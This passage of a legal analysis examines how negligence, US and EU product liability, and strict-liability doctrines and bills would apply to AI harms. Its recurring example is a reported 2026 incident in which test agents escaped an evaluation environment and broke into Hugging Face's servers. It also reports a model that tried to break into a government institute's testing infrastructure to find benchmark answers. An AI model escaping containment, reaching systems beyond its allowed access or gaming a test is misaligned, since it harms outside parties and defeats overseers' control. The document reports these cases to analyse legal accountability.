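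He relies on Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee responsible. A dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic, but the majority allowed the claim, emphasising that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. Hugging Face could make a similar argument, because for weeks OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.

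Under the new duty, Hugging Face could probably recover the cost of the cleanup. In his database example, Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could borrow from the CFAA to define what the developer must guard against, and that statute prohibits the sort of conduct involved in breaking into Hugging Face's servers. He usually writes of "releasing" an agent, and OpenAI never released the prototype. But he elsewhere wants negligence to cover models that escape from testing, so a court following him could extend the duty to agents that a developer runs internally. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

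Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule is meant to help with that. Normally a claimant who offers no evidence of carelessness loses before a jury hears the case. Courts already make an exception, known as res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents of a kind that ordinarily result from negligence, and many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan would extend the idea to AI, so that a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the claimant but wouldn't have to. He also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

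He suggests treating a model as having malfunctioned if it did something seriously unlawful and harmful by human standards, or if it violated a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. The July break-in meets both criteria. The agents had instructions to exploit software, but Hugging Face's live servers were not part of the exercise, and a company can reasonably expect another company's test to stay off its machines. Hugging Face could get its case to a jury using facts that OpenAI has already admitted, without finding an expert willing to testify against a leading laboratory. OpenAI would then try to persuade the jury that its precautions had been reasonable. The rule would help a victim even more against a developer that had published nothing about what went wrong.

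Inferring carelessness from the break-in alone assumes that such break-ins usually happen because somebody was careless. Weil, however, concludes from the July incident that a substantial risk remains even when a developer takes reasonable precautions. Anthropic and Google have since reported similar incidents, which could mean that the whole industry is careless or that reasonable care does not always prevent break-ins. If Weil is right, juries that make this inference will sometimes hold a careful developer liable for negligence, which is in effect strict liability.

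## AI as a product: European and American product liability

Product liability would let an injured third party, who cannot see how an AI lab works internally, recover damages without proving that the lab was negligent. The third party would still have to prove that the product was defective, and most complaints about AI concern its design, where product liability is least strict.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

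The flawed lemonade bottle had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it differed from its design. Liability for such defects is truly strict, but it fits AI badly because every copy of a model's weights is normally identical. A corrupted copy might count as having a manufacturing defect, but an exact copy that hacks somebody probably would not, unless a court accepted the developer's written rules for the model as its "design".

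Some claimants plead product liability against AI companies. In St. Clair v. X.AI, a woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at the request of users she has not identified. She has sued only the chatbot's maker, alleging manufacturing, design and warning defects as well as negligence, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

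A design defect affects every unit, and American courts use two tests for it. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for a toaster that catches fire, but people have few settled expectations about new technology. Most would expect a chatbot to make mistakes but would not expect a shopping assistant to break into a warehouse's computers.

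The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. In many states the claimant must also identify a safer alternative that the maker could reasonably have used. Suppose a coding agent occasionally deletes a stranger's database. If asking the user to confirm each deletion would have prevented this at little cost, the design is probably defective. If the only known remedy would have made the agent useless, the design may not be defective, and the stranger bears the loss, as in negligence. Claimants will find it easier to propose a safeguard outside the model, such as the confirmation step, than to prove that a differently trained model would have behaved better.

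California uses both the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test for design defects. Under the second test, since Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California also lets bystanders sue, even if they did not buy the product.

A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Third parties never read the instructions, so they must show that a better warning would have changed what the user did.

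Ramakrishnan concludes that the risk-utility and warning tests are close to negligence in content. He thinks the manufacturing and consumer expectations tests, in practice, mostly turn an inference of carelessness into a firm rule. Classifying AI as a product still helps victims somewhat. The court focuses on the product instead of what the developer's staff knew, and victims can usually sue anyone in the chain of distribution.

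### The European Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 law still governs earlier products, but lawyers disputed whether software was a product under it. A substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update could bring an older model under the new rules.

The new definition of a product includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the Directive's preamble names AI systems. Information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is only information. The claimant would reply that the defect lies in the system that produced it.

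The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, even for their own use, or sells it under their own name. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, the effect of other products connected to it and any cybersecurity requirements. How careful the maker was is not on the list, but it can still matter indirectly when judges decide what safety people are entitled to expect. In a 2009 case about car airbags, decided under the old directive, Germany's highest civil court asked which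 safety measures were technically possible and proportionate to the danger, an approach close to the American risk-utility test.

### What European victims can recover

Only human beings have a claim of their own under the Directive. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also recover for damaged property, unless they used it only for work, and for destroyed or corrupted data, unless they used it for work at all.

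Any professional use of data rules out compensation for its loss, whereas property is excluded only if it was used exclusively for work. Suppose an AI agent ruins a laptop that a photographer uses for both work and family life. She can claim for the laptop and for the loss of her private family pictures, but not for her clients' files or for a family picture that she also used in her professional portfolio.

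Companies, by contrast, cannot claim for ruined servers, lost business records or the cost of a cleanup. The Directive also excludes purely economic loss and breaches of privacy that cause none of the listed harms, although victims may have claims for these under other laws. For the losses it covers, it allows neither caps on damages nor contract terms that exclude liability.

### Evidence, defenses and time limits

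The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes each easier to prove. Once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

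A broader presumption covers technically complex cases, which will include many about AI. If the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving defect or causation even after disclosure, the court must presume that element once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They go further than the malfunction rule Ramakrishnan wants for American negligence law, under which a jury could still find for a developer that offered no rebuttal.

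A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. It can also argue that the defect arose after that. It cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by software, updates or missing security updates under its control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps that control, so it will seldom be able to use the defence.

The most important defense for AI protects a manufacturer from liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge does not matter. A developer could once have used this defense for an agent that unexpectedly hacked its way out of a task, but would struggle to do so after the publicity about Hugging Face. Member states may remove the defense, within limits.

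Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable business. The claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years when a personal injury was slow to appear.

Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. The supply is commercial if the developer charges for the software or asks for personal data for most purposes other than improving it. If a company builds a hobbyist's free component into its own product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in that component. Open-weight models will be harder to classify, because a company may give the weights away while selling hosted access to the same model, and it could be difficult to show that the free version is unrelated to the business.

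### National law and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. The German government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. A directive binds governments but does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so a victim's claim depends on the law of the country concerned. If that country is late, judges must interpret its existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and a victim whose claim still fails may have to seek compensation from the state.

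Companies that the Directive leaves out must rely mainly on national fault law, which varies. French law compensates economic loss fairly readily, while Germany's general negligence rule mostly protects people and property. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier for businesses as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among the EU's legislators, and it later did so.

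### Garcia and the American cases on software

American courts are still deciding whether software is a product. The leading AI case is Garcia v. Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia brought in Florida after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal trial judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

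A missing age check is a defect in the app, but a developer may argue that a harmful sentence the app produces is only expression. This distinction would matter less if an AI agent broke into a server, because the complaint would be about the agent's actions.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other courts may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it.

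Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites Ameer v. Lyft (2025), in which a Missouri appeal court held that a ride-hailing app was a product. In litigation over social media addiction, a federal court in California held in 2023 that certain design features could be products or parts of products. A California state court held in the same year that the platforms were not products, but let the negligence claims continue.

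Product law also attracts claimants against social media companies because it can help them avoid Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, observe that courts have begun to bypass this protection by treating addictive features as defective designs. Companies that generate content with their own models probably lack the protection anyway, so claimants against them have less need of this approach.

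### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question by declaring AI systems to be products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and had not become law by December 2026. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

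The bill would give claimants four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, careless warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, and an unreasonably dangerous defect. Only the last ground imposes strict liability, which applies even if the developer took all possible care. For careless design, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design was available, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The law firm Leake & Andersson notes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that the bill does not expressly define this term.

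Several of the bill's definitions favour victims. "Design" includes the system's unexpected skills or behaviours, so a developer could not easily argue that they fall outside the design. "Harm" includes financial injury, which would remove the economic loss problem for anyone entitled to sue. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would apply to any suit begun after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. States could keep or adopt stronger protections.

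Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act contains similar liability rules. She released a discussion draft in March 2026 but had not introduced the bill when Barnes & Thornburg described it that month in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

### The House draft and the model state bill

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. A discussion draft invites comments before a member formally introduces a bill. The draft addresses harm by AI agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Its focus on third parties distinguishes it from consumer-focused proposals.

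Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The new Congress may be more receptive, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, lists company liability among the subjects of the bills Democrats are preparing. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and could veto these bills.

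States could also act on their own. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model bill for state legislators to copy, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would treat every frontier model (roughly, a general-purpose model capable of serious harm if it ran without human control) as a product under state law, and its developer as the manufacturer. A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else's substantial and unforeseeable alteration of the model caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning would not count as such an alteration.

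The model bill keeps the traditional kinds of defect but gives courts further factors to consider. These include whether people could realistically stop the model in time, how well the developer protected the weights, and whether its testing was rigorous and independent. Many of these factors depend on what was "reasonable", so the bill would bring much of negligence law into the definition of a defect. The bill is stricter than ordinary negligence in one respect, because a developer that followed the state of the art could still be held liable. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

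### An escape during an internal test

None of these laws is well suited to an escape like the one in July 2026, because OpenAI had not sold the prototype and the victim was a company.

American common law is the clearest. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law, businesses are liable for harm to people or property caused by defective products they sell or distribute. OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but no sale of it led to the break-in. Hugging Face would also face the economic loss problem again.

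The European Directive goes further than American law because it can cover a product that is never sold. A product can enter service when its maker uses it commercially, provided that the first use is in the EU. A Paris laboratory that used an unreleased model to write its own software could therefore be liable if the model injured somebody. It is less certain that a safety test counts as first use, since the developer would argue that testing comes before use. Hugging Face's claim would fail in any case because it is a company and the Directive compensates only individuals. A hobbyist would have a better claim if the agents had destroyed their private data.

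The AI LEAD Act nearly covers the breach but falls short, apparently because of how it is drafted. It defines a developer to include someone who builds a system for their own use, and design to include testing, so careless testing could count as careless design. However, strict liability depends on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and a claimant alleging a defective design must normally prove that a safer alternative existed at that time. An unsold prototype cannot meet these conditions because no sale or distribution has taken place.

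The bill also defines a claimant broadly enough to include companies, and two section headings refer to harm to a "business". But the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so Hugging Face probably could not sue in its own name. Congress could fix both problems by adding a few words.

The model state bill is more promising on the question of sale. Its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a model for their own purposes, and its main liability clause applies to developers and deployers of a defective model without mentioning a sale. OpenAI could answer that the bill leaves the definition of a defect to existing state law, which assumes a sale. The bill does not define harm either, so a court could still apply the state's economic loss rule to the cleanup costs.

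### Can statutes widen the scope?

Ramakrishnan argues that such gaps prevent product liability from replacing negligence. Besides internal deployment, he describes an employee who steals model weights that the developer stored badly, and a foreign enemy who intercepts weights on the way to a government test. In another example, a developer gives a dangerous model to an outside tester without checking whether criminals have infiltrated the tester. A developer may also publish weights with no commercial motive. Negligence can apply in all of these cases, but product liability in its usual form does not.

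Courts have extended strict product liability beyond sales before. In Price v. Shell Oil (1970), California's highest court applied it to businesses that lease goods. But Ramakrishnan points out that such extensions all involved a commercial chain of distribution. He considers covering a model that never leaves the company a far more aggressive step, and he worries about the side effects. If a developer who publishes a model for free counts as a distributor despite having no commercial motive, a hobbyist who builds that model into a small public app presumably does too, and becomes liable for a defect they did not create.

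This is a strong reason for judges to be cautious, but legislators can set the boundaries directly. The European Directive covers commercial use by the maker and exempts non-commercial open-source software, so a law can cover internal use without making every hobbyist liable. The AI LEAD Act would generally protect someone who only licenses and uses a system, unless the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Ramakrishnan himself is open to strict product liability for certain egregious model behaviour, such as encouraging a user's clearly psychotic delusions.

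A wider statute would still have to define a defect in a model that nobody has offered for sale. A kettle that shocks its owner is defective because people are entitled to one that doesn't. It is harder to call a model defective because it can break into servers, since that ability is one of the things a test like ExploitGym is meant to measure. The more obvious failure is in the evaluation environment that let the model out. A legislature could treat the model and its environment as one product, but it would be simpler to make the developer liable for the escape without requiring proof of a defect.

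## Strict liability for dangerous activities and the bills that extend it to AI

Since the 1860s, English law has had a rule that makes someone pay when something escapes and causes damage, without proof of carelessness or a defect. John Rylands hired a contractor to build a reservoir for his mill in Lancashire. According to InforMEA's *John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks v Thomas Fletcher*, the contractor found several old coal shafts, badly filled with mining debris, but ignored them and finished the work. When the reservoir first filled, water broke through and flooded the mine of a neighbour, Thomas Fletcher. Rylands had to pay even though he had not been careless himself.

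### From reservoirs to dynamite

Justice Blackburn, who decided for Fletcher on appeal, held that a person who brings onto their land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at their peril. He allowed an exception if the victim was to blame, and perhaps if the cause was an act of God. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the result in 1868, but Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Later English judges interpreted "natural" broadly, and the rule nearly died out in the twentieth century, according to Estates Gazette.

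Blackburn's words fit the July breach well, because OpenAI gathered capable hacking agents on its computers for its own purposes and they escaped. But his rule was about land, and American courts have since developed separate rules for animals and for dangerous activities.

Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it bites a neighbour, however strong the cage. Under the traditional rule for dogs, an owner who was not careless is liable only if they knew that particular dog was dangerous, although many states now have stricter statutes. Weil compares frontier models to wild animals, but the rule for dogs may fit OpenAI better because its staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks before the attack. Either rule would apply to AI only by analogy.

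Explosives are the standard example of a dangerous activity. In Exner v. Sherman Power Construction (1931), a federal appeals court held a company liable for an explosion of its stored dynamite without asking whether it had been careful. Some states adopted strict liability for such activities much later, including Maine, whose highest court did so in Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting (2009, reproduced by Open Casebook). The Dyers still had to return to the trial court because the parties disputed whether the blasting had damaged their property.

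### The two American tests

The Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

1. a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. a likelihood that the harm will be great;
3. an inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care;
4. the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
5. the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it happens;
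6. the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Courts weigh the factors together. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, a gas leak case, a concurring judge wrote that a high risk of great harm was not enough by itself to make an activity abnormally dangerous (opinion on Cetient). The Restatement leaves the classification to the judge, though Missouri treats it as ultimately a question of fact, according to vLex's *Whether an Activity Is Ultrahazardous or Abnormally Dangerous* (2016).

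Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) sets two conditions for strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Where the activity takes place and its value to the community are no longer separate factors. A developer in a state that follows the older version can therefore argue that its work is too valuable for strict liability, but under the newer version it would have to raise that argument as part of another issue.

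Both versions cover physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to property. Hugging Face would have serious difficulty recovering under either, because its loss was mostly the cost of cleanup. It would again have to argue that code running on its machines had damaged them.

### The argument for including frontier AI

Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Porcaro both want courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI like dynamite. They start from the premise that frontier models can seriously harm strangers. Porcaro bases this on AI companies' own accounts of models rapidly getting better at finding security flaws and breaking into systems.

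Advocates of strict liability also argue that reasonable care does not remove the danger. Porcaro points out that a model accepts almost any text as input and does not respond the same way every time, so its guardrails will inevitably be imperfect. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, adds that alignment is an unsolved technical problem. A developer could follow every known best practice and still release a model that helps somebody shut down a city's power grid.

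If both premises hold, frontier AI belongs in the same category as blasting, and a court does not have to decide what careful training or testing would have looked like.

Weil also thinks negligence law covers too few of a defendant's decisions. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, by examining how a developer tested its model but not whether it should have trained or released it. He thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably not be liable for negligence if a criminal then bypassed the safeguards to run an enormous internet scam, even if the developer's engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

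The scam is an awkward example, though, because its victims would have lost money without any injury or damage to property, so the existing rule for dangerous activities would probably not help them either. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied the rule to physical harm and that a claim over stolen data would not be a "slam-dunk". He thinks they could extend it, especially where a cyberattack causes physical damage. Covering purely financial losses would require changing the law, not just applying it in a new way.

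### Does the danger survive reasonable care?

Most of the argument depends on this premise, and the July breach is weaker evidence for it than it first seemed. Weil relied on the breach before OpenAI disclosed the warnings of May, June and early July. If a reasonably careful company would have stopped the tests after those warnings, reasonable care could have prevented the attack.

Courts have refused to impose strict liability when reasonable care could have prevented the harm. In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court declined to treat shipping the chemical as abnormally dangerous, because a leak of that kind results from carelessness, which negligence law can deal with. OpenAI could argue that the same is true of a failure in its evaluation environment. Hugging Face may argue both that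 OpenAI was careless and that care would not have prevented the harm, but evidence for one claim tends to weaken the other.

There is other evidence that the danger persists. Porcaro notes that OpenAI's tests led to at least four breaches, and that a model being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to break into the institute's testing infrastructure to find answers to an impossible benchmark. But carelessness could also explain these incidents, as it could those at Anthropic and Google.

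Whether reasonable care can remove the risk may depend on whether a model is being tested or released. A developer can run a test on machines with no physical connection to the outside world, which would remove most of the risk of a break-in but make the test slower and less realistic. Training raises the same issue when the model learns by acting on real software. The claim that risk remains despite reasonable care is more convincing for a released model, because it has to be connected to customers and anyone can try to talk it into misbehaving.

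### Common usage, place and value

Hundreds of millions of people use AI, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A claimant would argue that the relevant activity is training rather than use. A judgment on explosives by Alaska's highest court, published by Justia, supports this argument. The court relied on the explanation that few people make, store or use high explosives, although many construction projects need them.

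Developers can answer that courts interpret "common usage" broadly. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that an activity can count as common if a large fraction of the community does it, like driving, or if it is pervasive in the community, even if only one company does it. A single gas company may qualify because its pipes run everywhere. Courts have also found dams, fireworks displays and the transport of hazardous substances to be common. A widely used AI model somewhat resembles the gas network, but a test of hacking agents with their filters switched off seems closer to an explosives store, because few companies run such tests and the public does not use them.

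Shavell thinks courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Suppose one person in a town does something dangerous enough to justify strict liability. If many neighbours start doing it too, each poses the same danger as the first person did, but strict liability no longer applies because the activity has become common. Shavell found no other country with this restriction, and traces it to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938. His argument is persuasive as policy, but a claimant in an American court would still have to deal with the requirement.

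Location matters for blasting because a charge in a desert threatens fewer people than one in a city. Physical distance does little to limit the harm an AI agent with internet access can cause. A court could instead treat the network as the place of the activity. Testing a hacking model would then be appropriate on an isolated machine, but not on one where a single software flaw could give the model internet access.

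Of the factors for strict liability, value to the community favors developers most. TechNet (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told Rhode Island legislators that strict liability typically applies to inherently dangerous activities, not to general-purpose technologies that nearly every sector uses. Cyber tests are also valuable, because developers learn from them what someone could do by misusing a model. But blasting companies pay for the damage they do even though tunnels and mines are useful too. Weil answers that developers and their customers should be willing to bear the cost if the benefits really exceed the risks.

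### One technology with many dangers

Even when strict liability applies to an activity, the Second Restatement limits it to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In Foster v. Preston Mill (1954), blasting operations frightened mother mink on a nearby farm, and the mink killed their young. Washington's highest court refused to impose strict liability because blasting is considered abnormally dangerous for its flying debris and shock waves, not for its effect on mink.

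The characteristic danger of a frontier model is much harder to name, because the same model may write a poem, give bad medical advice, help with a fraud or break into a server. If the activity is "developing frontier AI" and any resulting harm counts, strict liability is no longer limited to a characteristic danger. A court that counted only hacking and biological weapons would have to explain why it excluded a deadly dosing error. Ramakrishnan calls foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's leading systems, "polymathic and protean", and argues that negligence suits them better because it can adapt to each use.

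A claimant can avoid much of this objection by defining the activity narrowly. Running hacking-capable agents with reduced safeguards is a single activity with an obvious danger, which materialized at Hugging Face. This argument is considerably stronger than the claim that all frontier AI is abnormally dangerous, but it does little to help people harmed by ordinary released products.

Misuse further complicates liability for releases. vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) explains that a defendant remains strictly liable when a third party's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct causes the harm, but that the Restatement takes no position on intentional acts. In the Alaska case Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund (1978), the court held the companies behind an explosives storage site near Anchorage liable even though thieves had deliberately blown it up to hide their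 theft. A developer whose model a criminal used as a weapon would have to distinguish that decision.

### The ARCH model bill

A legislature can classify an activity as ultrahazardous without waiting for a court to weigh six factors. On 24 July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for this purpose, the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm (ARCH) Act. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) describes the bill as extending the strict liability that already governs other ultrahazardous activities to the most powerful AI systems. Like the institute's product liability bill, it has no legal force until a state adopts it.

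Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* classifies the development, training and release of a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. It applies to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a bracketed figure that a state could change. The model must also be capable of causing catastrophic harm. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

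Strict liability under the bill extends only to catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

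Deaths and injuries count whether they happen in one event or accumulate over twelve months across one developer's models. One strange result is that the family of a person killed by a model might not know whether they have a claim until 99 other people have died. If fewer die, the family must rely on existing law.

The bill would not cover the Hugging Face breach because the breach did too little harm. Nobody died or was injured, nothing suggests property damage anywhere near $1 billion, and the agents did not disable a service that a state depends on. The lack of a release would not exempt the breach, since the bill also covers development and training. If the same agents had shut down a regional power grid, OpenAI would have been strictly liable under the bill.

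Hugging Face would have one argument left. The clause that classifies frontier AI as abnormally dangerous refers to the state's common law and is not itself limited to catastrophes, and another clause preserves every existing claim. A victim of a smaller accident could argue that the legislature has now decided the question courts use the six factors to decide, so ordinary strict liability applies to physical harm of any size. The developer would reply that the bill's stated purpose is to deal with catastrophes. A legislature that copies the text should say which reading it wants, because developers would face far more liability under the first.

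### Judging the model's conduct by a human standard

Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have tried a different approach, in which liability depends on whether the model did something that would be a tort or crime if a human had done it. This avoids having to decide whether AI in general is dangerous. Weil summarises the principle as saying that if neither the user nor a company that modified the model was at fault, the developer should pay, however careful it was.

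None of these bills has passed. In Rhode Island, Representative Lauren Carson introduced H5224 in January 2025, and Senator Victoria Gu introduced a companion bill, S0358, the following month. House and Senate committees held them for further study, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists the Senate bill as dead since June 2025. Carson introduced H8052 in February 2026, and a committee held it for further study on 26 March, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced New York's bill in June 2025, and it went back to committee in January 2026 (BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025)). It will lapse when the legislative session ends at the end of 2026.

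Gu said that her bill was about accidental harms, in which a system misbehaves in a way "the user never intended", as What's Up Newp (2025) reports. Under the House version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), the victim must establish four things:

1. They were not a user of the model.
2. They suffered actual harm, of the kind that an ordinary negligence claim requires, and the model's conduct caused it.
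3. The conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it.
4. Neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Many torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer intended or knew, so the bill has courts presume that a model had the required state of mind if a person who acted the same way would have had it. The developer can try to rebut this with evidence about the particular case, but cannot simply argue that machines have no mental states. TechNet objected that AI systems have no intent and that the presumption is an unworkable fiction. But the presumption doesn't require anyone to believe that models have minds. A court only has to decide what state of mind a person would have had when doing the same things, which is easy in the case of a break-in.

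The developer has two defences. It can prove that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job, or that the harm came from a "capabilities failure", meaning that the model did less than the user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human. If a model translates a difficult contract as well as a competent human translator would, the developer is not strictly liable for a mistake in the translation. TechNet replied that no human standard exists for a system that does nearly everything, which is close to Ramakrishnan's objection to treating models as employees.

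The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses almost the same wording but covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Rhode Island's 2025 text also covers some copies and modified versions, but its cost thresholds appear to contain a drafting error. A fine-tuned copy counts as a new covered model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and as a derivative if it cost no more than $1 million. A copy fine-tuned for $5 million seems to be neither, unless somebody combines it with other software.

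### The breach under the 2025 text

If the prototype met the size thresholds, Hugging Face would satisfy most of the bill's conditions. It was not using the model, and a person who broke into its servers and took credentials would have committed a crime. OpenAI could hardly claim that its agents had met the standard of care for software engineers. The economic loss rule might also be less of a problem, because it formally limits the duty of care, and the bill requires only the harm element of negligence. OpenAI would answer that cleanup costs without property damage are not the kind of harm the bill requires.

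The condition about users creates a problem in an internal test, where the only user is the developer. If OpenAI's staff could reasonably have anticipated the break-in because of the earlier warnings, the condition fails and strict liability does not apply, so OpenAI would be in a better position the more it knew. Hugging Face would argue that "the user" must mean somebody other than the developer, and a sensible court would probably agree, since the condition is there to identify cases in which another person is to blame. Adding the words "other than the developer" would remove the doubt.

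### What changed in 2026

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) keeps the comparison with human conduct and the presumption about mental states but changes much of the rest.

| | H5224 (2025) | H8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Very large models and some modified copies | Any AI system |
| Who can claim | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
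| Conduct of a user or intermediary that excuses the developer | They intended the model's conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | They intended it or caused it by negligence |
| What the two defences defeat | Strict liability | Any liability, including under common law and existing statutes |

The change about users and intermediaries helps victims who might otherwise have nobody to recover from. For example, a business may know that its AI agent occasionally attacks other systems and take every sensible precaution, but the agent attacks one anyway. The 2026 text makes the developer liable for that attack. Under the 2025 text, the developer escapes strict liability because the business could have anticipated the attack, and the victim may be unable to recover from the business because it was careful.

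The wider coverage is harder to defend. H8052 defines a developer as anyone who trains a system or fine-tunes an existing one, so a small firm that adapts an open model for its own records could qualify. PRA Group, a debt-collection business, complained in its *Memorandum in Opposition to Rhode Island HB 8052* (2026) that the text would cover parties its sponsors probably had not meant to target. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed the bill, arguing that the original developer of a model has little knowledge of how others use it and little control over them. That objection is fair for a hobbyist's model, but it does not apply when the developer was running the model itself.

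The new defences are the most serious problem, because they could leave some victims worse off than they are today. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a wrong dose, and its developer had carelessly ignored a cheap fix for that error. The patient could sue the developer for negligence under existing law. Under H8052, the developer would have an absolute defence, despite its carelessness, if it proved that the system had met the standard for pharmacists.

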